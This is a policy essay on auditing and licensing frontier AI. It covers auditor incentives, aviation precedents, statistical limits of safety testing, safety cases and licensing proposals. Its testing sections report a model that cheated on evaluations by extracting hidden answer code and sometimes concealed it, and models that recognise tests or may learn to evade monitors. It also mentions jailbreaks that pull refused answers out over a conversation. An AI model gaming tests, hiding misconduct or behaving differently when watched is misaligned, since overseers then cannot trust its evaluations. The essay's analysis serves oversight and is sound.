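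Liability raises L, but the injured person has to show that the auditor had a duty to look for the fault. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about breast implants that a French manufacturer had filled with industrial silicone. It held that a notified body had no general duty to inspect the factory unannounced or examine the devices, and had to act only once it had evidence that something might be wrong. National law would determine whether patients could claim damages. An AI catastrophe could also cause losses far larger than an auditor's assets or insurance.

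The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO's licence to be revoked if models it has verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, which the developer failed to make. This strongly discourages leniency, but it might also encourage long, defensive reports that list every conceivable weakness, making it hard for officials to pick out the serious ones.

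The best evidence on these reforms comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution.

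The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It is also easier for an engineer to re-measure a chimney than for an official to repeat a year-long review of a laboratory's decisions. Still, random assignment and central payment go further than anything in the Illinois or California laws, and the experiment suggests that it is not enough to forbid payment that depends on the audit's result.

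### The Boeing 737 MAX

Delegation is harder to defend in aviation, which had detailed standards and an experienced regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain Boeing employees make, on its behalf, many of the findings needed to certify an aircraft. The FAA certified the 737 MAX this way in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

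A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The reviewers also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development and that key FAA certification staff had not known about the change.

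The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, gave evidence of the conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation, with a result he considered catastrophic. At least four employees who acted for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency.

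A special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's system of delegating certification work to manufacturers was sound, and recommended improving it. Congress kept the system too, but a December 2020 law required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the delegated work and to review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react before delegating decisions on critical design features.

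The comparison with AI is limited because the FAA's delegates worked for Boeing, while Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer, which should face less pressure. The inquiries also found that the FAA couldn't supervise delegated work on a system it didn't understand. That finding applies more directly to AI, and the FAA had far more technical staff than Illinois is likely to assign to frontier AI. A state that reads only a redacted report is also less likely to notice that a developer has changed something important since the audit.

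The FRONTIER Act does better on this point because the IVO reports directly to the government and must describe any limits on its access. Some in the industry consider this excessive. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements in an earlier draft.

### A weak framework can pass

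Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. That is accurate in that an auditor verifies whether a developer keeps its promises, but the auditor doesn't verify that the promises would protect anyone.

Suppose one developer promises to block 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon and releases a model that blocks 97%. Another promises 60% and releases a model that blocks 62%. If their tests are comparable, the first model lets through 3% of dangerous requests and the second lets through 38%. But the auditor should report a material deviation at the first company and could give the second a clean report, so a reader who saw only the published summaries might choose the more dangerous model.

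If a developer has promised only to "consider" its test results, the auditor may accept minutes of a meeting as evidence that it did. Illinois does require a framework to describe how the developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate and how it uses third parties to assess them. The auditor can check that the review took place and that the developer consulted the third parties. But a developer that released a model after the third parties told it that its safeguards were poor may still have complied, unless its framework required it to act on their advice.

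Illinois, like New York, bans false or misleading statements, which provides a limited way to question whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The Illinois ban is part of Section 10, so the auditor should compare the developer's public claims with its internal evidence. The auditor would have something to report if a developer called its 62% filter "highly effective", but not if it published the figure without comment.

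## How far an examiner can check a safety claim

An auditor would have to test the model, or assess someone else's tests, to find out whether a developer's safeguards work and not only whether the developer keeps its promises. How much those tests can establish depends on what the developer claims.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that OpenAI published in July with three new models, is fairly typical. OpenAI treats all three as "High" in capability for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. It says that none of them reaches High for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of better AI, and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. An examiner would have to check three claims separately:

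- The model lacks a dangerous capability (here, self-improvement).
- Safeguards stop people from misusing the dangerous capabilities it does have (here, hacking and biology).
- The model will behave outside the tests as it did in them.

Developers often leave the last claim unstated, but the other two depend on it. For any one danger, a developer needs to establish only one of those two. A model that can't help anyone make a weapon doesn't need a filter against weapon requests, and a good enough filter makes the capability matter less, as long as nobody steals the model.

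Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, applies two standard terms for judging such evidence. A measure is valid if it accurately reflects what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. China's 1,000-question test is fairly reliable, but it would not be a valid measure of whether a model can hack.

### Showing that a model can't do something

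One demonstration is enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI believes that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An examiner could confirm this by watching Astra do it. To show that a model lacks a capability, an examiner has to argue from its failures, but a model can also fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too little computing time, because the test is broken, or because it didn't try.

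It can also cheat, which makes both its failures and its successes hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's three models. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one software task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

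| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Cheating doesn't show whether a model can do the task, and discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the figures robust.

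METR nevertheless concluded that Sol didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI made the stronger claim that Sol didn't meet the High threshold, which is lower than Critical. METR's conclusion is consistent with that claim but doesn't confirm it. OpenAI also had a right to approve METR's text.

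Testers can also run out of hard tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking task that models complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports its February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than the trend. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit on how much text the model could process.

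AISI imposed that limit, 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep results comparable between models, and acknowledges that it understates what they can do. In larger exercises it allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably still have improved with more. A model may therefore fail an examiner's test only because the examiner allowed too few tokens.

In those larger exercises, models attack a simulated company network after being given initial access. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one network in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. With so few attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. Even if the model had failed all ten, AISI couldn't have ruled out a success rate of 25%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about one time in eighteen.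 The networks had no active defences, so the results may overstate what the model could do against a real company. AISI had already tested an earlier version of the model, which was weaker.

### Novices in a laboratory

Testing whether AI helps people do dangerous biology requires studying people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial to date. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

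Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial was too small to prove that AI doesn't help novices, though a developer might cite it as proof. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. They calculated that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

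The participants with AI also had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't give novices the skills of virologists, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026 or about people with better training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

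AISI got a more alarming result from a different measure. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The two findings are compatible, since a person can write a workable plan and still fail to keep cells alive. An examiner should ask for both results, because a developer that wanted a reassuring number would choose the laboratory trial, while one that wanted to justify expensive safeguards would choose the protocols.

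### Broken tests

An examiner can confirm a developer's score by repeating the test, but this doesn't show that the test is valid. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop using that popular programming test, because models had increasingly seen its contents in training, and to use SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

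The auditors ran an automated filter over the 731 public tasks, which flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed the agents' work judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all 731). In a separate review, five software engineers looked at each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). Some tasks rejected correct solutions or left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, which made models look worse than they were. Others accepted incomplete solutions, which made models look better than they were.

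The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. On the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models passed by copying solutions from the projects' histories.

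Developers rely on coding tests like this one to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The audit took a lot of expert work, and OpenAI could do it because it had the tasks, the models' attempts and the grading software.

### Rare failures of a safeguard

Suppose a developer claims that its filter lets through fewer than one in 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon. An examiner sends the model *n* independent requests, and the filter blocks them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run like this is

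(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a filter with exactly that rate must have no more than a 5% chance of producing the clean run:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

To support a claim that a model fails less than once in 1,000 requests with 95% confidence, an examiner needs about 3,000 test requests without a failure. The number needed is roughly three divided by the claimed failure rate, so a claim of one in a million would take about three million requests without a failure. If the examiner plans to tolerate one failure, testing the one-in-1,000 claim takes about 4,740 requests.

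A filter has to be much better than the developer claims to pass the test reliably. One that fails once in 2,000 requests, half the promised rate, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 requests without a failure. Failing the test doesn't prove the claim false. A filter that fails at exactly the promised rate of one in 1,000 would be expected to fail three times in 3,000 requests, and would fail seven or more times only about 3% of the time. Seven or more failures would therefore be good evidence against the claim, but one to six would leave the question open.

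The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent and randomly sampled from the kind of request the developer's claim covers. If an examiner writes 30 questions and rewords each of them 100 times, the 3,000 requests provide much less information than 3,000 independent ones would, because a filter that catches one version of a question will usually catch the others.

People who want to build a weapon look for a request that gets past the filter rather than choosing requests at random. Suppose a certain odd phrase defeats the filter every time but would turn up in only one in ten million randomly chosen requests. The filter would almost certainly pass the examiner's test, but an attacker who discovered the phrase could use it whenever they liked and post it online.

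To learn how well the filter resists attackers, an examiner has to imitate them by paying skilled people to look for a way past it (a "jailbreak") and recording how long they take. If four specialists find nothing in 200 hours, that supports a claim that the filter would stop attackers with similar skills and patience. A jailbreak that works repeatedly refutes any claim that the filter can't be beaten, though people may still argue about how serious it is, as they did over a disputed jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5.

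Counting refusals can be misleading even without a clever attacker. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a 13 November 2026 Anthropic paper arguing that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A model may refuse a dangerous question at first, then answer it after the user gradually changes the subject or rephrases the question. The developer in the example would need to state its failure rate per conversation or, better, per determined user.

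Short deadlines reduce the evidence about attackers first, because a search by specialists takes weeks, while a computer can send 3,000 requests in an afternoon. Evaluators rarely get that long. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with Astra before its public release. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

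### Behaviour outside the tests

Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that test results are informative about a model outside the specific settings of the test. Part of the difficulty is that users will do things no tester thought of. The harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently as a result. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its test environment, though METR didn't report how often. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

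Repeating tests that a model can recognise doesn't show how it behaves outside such tests. Over 3,000 trials, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would produce the same clean results as one that behaves well regardless.

Sol cheated and sometimes concealed it, but METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, because OpenAI would then probably notice something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. METR could become more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. The argument has some force, but a company that catches clumsy cheating hasn't shown that it would catch careful cheating. It also leaves a developer with no test result that would settle the matter, because a low rate of detected misconduct can mean either that the model misbehaves less or that it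 hides its misconduct better.

An examiner would need other evidence to tell these apart. It would help to know whether the developer penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning, since that could teach the model to hide them. OpenAI has avoided such penalties, which METR counts in the company's favour. Records of the model's real work inside the company would also help. METR thinks nobody can confirm through the usual pre-release evaluation that models aren't just getting better at evading the monitors, because confirming this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Of the examiners described so far, the EU's AI Office is the best placed to get that access.

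The amount of testing required is another limit. Showing that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 long tasks also takes about 3,000 trials without misbehavior, but each trial is now an entire project. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks. At that rate, 3,000 attempts would use 300 billion tokens, and somebody would still have to check the records for misconduct.

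The evidence still has some value. Mallen also told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task when they cheat.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965. Other industries have since adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four components: an objective, a scope, evidence and an argument that connects them.

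For the developer in earlier sections whose filter blocks 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon, the objective might be to show that releasing the model won't materially raise the chance of a biological attack. The scope would be one version of the model, on the company's own website, with the filter on. The evidence could be a trial with novices, the filter's test results and the number of hours specialists spent looking for a jailbreak. The developer would then need an argument for why somebody who gets an answer to one request in twenty still couldn't build a weapon.

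An examiner can challenge specific parts of such a document. For example, the novices may have used an older model, or the scope may leave out a thief who runs a stolen copy without the filter. The objective also has to concern an outcome, so it isn't enough to say that the company followed a standard or tested the model with the best available methods. An Illinois auditor, however, will check roughly that.

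In *Safety Cases*, an AISI report, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers. OpenAI has begun to use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and proposed guidelines for writing them before starting or continuing a large reinforcement learning run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and any senior reviewer can veto the run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes.

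The dissenting report might be the most useful part of the file for an outside examiner, because it would contain the best objections that insiders could think of. Under the guidelines, auditors should have enough access to verify the argument, but the reviewers with a veto all work for OpenAI.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, doubt that most AI safety cases qualify as safety cases. Engineers traditionally start a safety case when they start the design, and they change the design as they identify hazards. AI developers and researchers have tended to write theirs around the time of the decision to release a finished model, and to argue that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided.

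### Aircraft and reactors

Regulators also approve aircraft and nuclear reactors on incomplete evidence. Aviation rules require a failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. To show that by testing alone, a manufacturer would have to fly for three billion hours without such a failure, which would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years. Aviation regulators are still generally seen as checking manufacturers' claims rather than only recording them.

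Aviation regulators can accept far less testing because they understand why an aircraft works. Suppose each of two flight computers fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, and engineers can check the independence by inspecting the wiring and power supply. Feakins and colleagues say that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests.

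The same reasoning applies to some of what surrounds an AI model. An examiner can inspect the isolated computers on which a developer trains its models, the security around the stored weights, and the rule on who may halt a training run. These are matters of ordinary engineering and management, so the examiner can judge them much as a nuclear inspector would.

No one can yet trace a large model's behaviour to its billions of parameters the way an engineer traces a failure to a valve, so the examiner has to rely more on tests. OpenAI says that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Models also change every few months, so they have less time to build up a record than an aircraft type, which may fly in much the same form for decades.

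Independence is also harder to establish against an attacker. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and a separate filter blocks 95% of the rest, only one in 400 should get through, but somebody who disguises a request as a homework question may fool both. Nuclear regulators handle deliberate attacks by specifying the kind of attacker that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. An AI regulator could do the same, for example by requiring safeguards to withstand a skilled person working for 200 hours. That would give examiners something definite to test, though the regulator would need to revise the figure as jailbreaks spread and attackers got help from AI.

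### Refuting, supporting and recording

Claims that something is impossible are the easiest to refute. If a developer says that its model can't break into a simulated network, or that nobody can get past its filter, an examiner needs only one reproducible counterexample. Numerical claims take more work, but an examiner with access to the model can refute those too. For example, seven failures in 3,000 requests would refute a claim that the failure rate is much lower than that.

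An examiner can support a claim if it is narrow enough, such as that a named version of a model, with its filter on, fails on fewer than one in 1,000 requests from a defined set, or that specialists spent 200 hours on it without finding a jailbreak. The examiner could also confirm that the developer ran the tests it describes and held the model back until it passed. This support lapses when the developer changes the model, unless someone shows that the change doesn't affect the claim.

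For now, an examiner can only record other claims, so that people can compare them with what happens later. These include forecasts of what a model will be able to do after training, and assurances that a model that recognises tests will behave just as well when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. They also include OpenAI's statement that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. Even after testing each safeguard, an examiner couldn't tell whether that statement is true until OpenAI or a legislature says how much risk is acceptable.

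## The case for and against a licence before release

An agency that licensed frontier models would have to decide on incomplete evidence while the developer waited. China makes companies wait for approval before they offer AI services to the public, mainly to control the services' output. No Western country requires a licence for models to guard against catastrophic risk, but researchers, politicians and campaigners have repeatedly proposed one since 2023.

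### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, describes two possible licences. A deployment licence would require a developer to show that its model met set safety standards before releasing it widely, much as a drug company must show test results before selling a drug. For a development licence, examiners would look at the company before the model existed, and might check its security against theft, its records of past incidents and its risk assessment for the next training run.

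The paper gives two main reasons for the earlier licence. Somebody can steal a model before its release, and companies use models internally and show them to testers long before launch. It also cites precedents, such as the special certificate an experimental aircraft needs before it flies in the United States. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, carry out security risk assessments and accept inspections. But Anderljung and colleagues didn't want licences for the models of 2023. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate.

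Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for licensing in the same year. As *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes it, a licence would depend on the developer maintaining programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the regulator could audit applicants. These conditions mostly concern the company, so a regulator could have granted a licence without judging whether a particular model was dangerous.

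Two years later the same senators introduced a bill that didn't require a licence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request, and couldn't release the model until it did. The fine for a breach would be at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's fine for failing to register. The department would report on the risks it found, but the developer wouldn't have to pass the tests and could release the model immediately after an alarming report.

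The bill would leave licensing for later, giving the department 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including licensing requirements. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and hasn't become law. A longer draft from Senator Blackburn's office, which also covers children's safety online, has sections with matching headings, so the testing programme may return as part of a larger package.

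*Model Legislation* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, was much more demanding. The blogger thezvi went through it clause by clause in *RTFB*. A new federal agency would have issued four separate permits for the most worrying systems, covering the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment. Each permit would have applied to one specific thing, such as a particular collection of chips or a final version of a model for a specified group of users. A developer that made a substantial change would have had to apply again. Specialised tools, such as those for weather forecasting, would have had a fast track with a form of less than two pages.

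Examiners would have scored each application, reviewing its substance at almost every point. For a training permit, they would have considered whether the developer had a theory that predicted the model's capabilities, and whether it planned to stop training if the model departed from the forecast. For deployment, they would have looked for evidence that the model was "robustly aligned" (that it would reliably behave as intended). They would also have asked whether the company could shut the model down and whether the model could help people make biological weapons.

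thezvi liked many of these questions but not the scoring. The bill set no pass mark, so a company could spend a fortune on a model without knowing whether it would be allowed to sell it. The score also took account of the applicant's reputation, which could let officials lock out newcomers or people they disliked. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an unconstitutional "prior restraint", the legal term for a government ban on speech before anyone has spoken. American courts are very hostile to prior restraints, but they haven't settled how far a model counts as speech.

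The group's next draft was narrower and exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Independent auditors would have certified that a system had adequate safeguards. A federal office would then have reviewed the audit and could have demanded more before issuing a deployment permit. Congress has enacted neither version.

Other writers have started from medicines regulation. *Certified Safe* sets out a detailed scheme for approving frontier models and assesses whether it would work. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They pointed out that an AI product is hard to define, that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of many of the harms, and that several companies may share the work of building and deploying a system. They considered approval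 plausible but warned against copying the FDA's model without a lot of experimentation first.

### Washington and California in 2026

In spring 2026, the White House was preparing an executive order that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared to an FDA for AI. The comparison was misleading because, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), the leaked draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. It asked companies for 90 days of access to models before launch, but they could refuse. President Trump still withdrew the order on the day of the planned signing because he thought it might slow American companies down.

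Trump signed a weaker order on 2 June that cut the 90 days to 30 and kept the clause against any "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In July the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan repeated that the administration wouldn't require formal licences, as PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports.

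Outside the White House, the summer's attacks by escaped AI agents revived the idea of a licence before release. Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, who did pioneering work on neural networks, called for an approval system like the FDA's. The day before that report, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a similar proposal. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the federal standards institute, write measurable safety standards, and that no covered model be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets them. This would work as a licence granted by the auditor, though Cantwell doesn't call it one.

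Other proposals stop short of requiring a licence before release. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asks the Senate for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before they are deployed, including for use inside the company. In November, a group of experts convened by California's governor recommended state safety standards and independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Whether a developer would have to pass the tests before release depends on how the legislature turns the recommendations into law.

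The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes an alternative that industry and government might agree on, based on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Brokers must register with FINRA, which can expel them, so an AI version could acquire many of the powers of a licensing agency without being one. Other proposals, including the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill by Anthropic, would let the government halt a dangerous model without licensing models in general.

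Democrats will control Congress in 2027, but there is no consensus on which ideas to enact, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Any licensing law would also need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### Four premises

Most arguments for a licence depend on four claims:

1. Some harms are so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards.
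2. Examiners can recognise dangerous models in advance.
3. Examiners' mistakes cost less than the mistakes developers and customers would make without them.
4. The law can reach everyone who is able to build such models.

If the first premise is false, lawsuits and insurance may be enough. If any of the others is false, a licence might be desirable in principle and still do little good.

### Harms that nobody can pay for

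The Common Dreams essay *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues for the first claim from company law. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and society accepts this because insurance, bonds and compensation funds usually cover the harm a company does to others. Somebody can compensate the victims of an explosion at a chemical plant, but nobody could do so after a catastrophe that killed a large part of the population.

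The problem also arises with harms far smaller than extinction. The essay cites a reported valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic. Suppose a company of that value has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss to the world is $100 billion, but its shareholders can't lose more than $2 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $20 billion. A company that cared only about its shareholders would ignore four-fifths of the expected loss. Compulsory insurance could in theory help, but Lorica (2026) points out in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that insurers have little historical data from which to set a price.

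A critic can accept all this and still reject licensing, because a government has other ways to act before harm occurs. It can require tests and good security, inspect the company, and fine it for a breach before anyone has been hurt. The EU already does much of this without making companies wait for a permit.

A licence shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. Under a system of fines, the regulator has to prove that the developer broke a rule, so the developer can release a model even if tests neither confirm nor refute the claim that it is safe. Under licensing, the developer has to prove its case, and the same evidence keeps the model off the market. Tests leave many of the most important claims about frontier models unresolved, so the choice between fines and licences could decide most of the hard cases. Licensing therefore gives more protection, but it also blocks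 many models that would have been harmless.

### Recognising a dangerous model

*Frontier AI Regulation* itself raises the main objection to the second premise. It argues that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected, and uses this as a reason to regulate. But an examiner would also miss capabilities that nobody can detect. The tests have improved a lot since 2023, but a model may now recognise when it is being tested and behave differently.

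A medicine is also easier to approve than a model. The company submits a fixed compound for a named disease, then sells the same pill it tested. But a model gains new abilities when its developer connects it to new tools or when users find better ways of instructing it. The Center for AI Policy's first draft required a new permit for added "features", and thezvi couldn't tell whether that covered something as small as a new button.

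Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* says that a licensing agency would need clear criteria and standards for its tests, which could take months or years to establish. It summarises *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), an article by a group of mostly Stanford researchers. The full article examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and concludes that each has serious feasibility problems and that many of the objections to licensing also apply to registration. New York provides some evidence against the objections to registration, because the state opened its portal about eight months after the governor signed the final law. It managed this partly by asking companies for so little, so its speed is almost no guide to how long it would take to write standards for judging a model.

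Supporters of licensing need only examiners who can identify dangerous models noticeably better than chance and grant permission in stages. A first licence might cover a few hundred vetted customers, and a second could follow once the developer had reported what those customers managed to do. Examiners can also compare a developer's forecasts with the model's results. If a developer forecasts that a model will solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks and it solves 60%, the examiner learns that the developer doesn't understand its own model, even if the examiner can't tell what the score means. The model bill's training permit relied on such comparisons. This method would work less well if a company made vague or high forecasts to avoid being surprised.

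### A hundred models

Suppose 100 models apply for a licence and two of them are dangerous. The examiners catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly refuse 10% of the safe ones. On average they refuse

(0.8 × 2) + (0.1 × 98) = 1.6 + 9.8 = 11.4 models

Of those refusals, 9.8 are mistakes, or 86%. The examiners also approve 0.4 dangerous models.

Six out of seven of the agency's refusals are wrong. Safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones that wrongly refusing a small share of them produces more refusals than correctly refusing a large share of the dangerous ones. The agency still reduces the danger to the public. For every 100 models, it cuts the number of dangerous ones that reach the public from two to 0.4, which lowers the share of dangerous models on the market from 2% to about 0.45%.

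The share of wrong refusals depends heavily on who has to apply:

| Dangerous models among 100 applicants | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that are wrong | Dangerous models approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 86% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 53% | 2 |
| 30 | 24 | 7 | 23% | 6 |

This is a good reason to license only the most capable models. A law that made every start-up apply would give the regulator many more safe models to examine but very few more dangerous ones.

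Whether the review is worth having depends on what the mistakes cost. If a wrong refusal costs the developer and its customers $5 billion, and each of the 88.2 safe models that pass loses $200 million while it waits, the total is about $67 billion. The review prevents 1.6 dangerous releases, so it pays for itself if the average dangerous model would have done more than about $42 billion of damage. Damage of $1 billion, roughly where New York's definition of a catastrophe starts, would fall far short of that threshold, while a model that helped somebody start a pandemic would exceed it many times over. People who disagree about licensing often disagree about which of these to expect.

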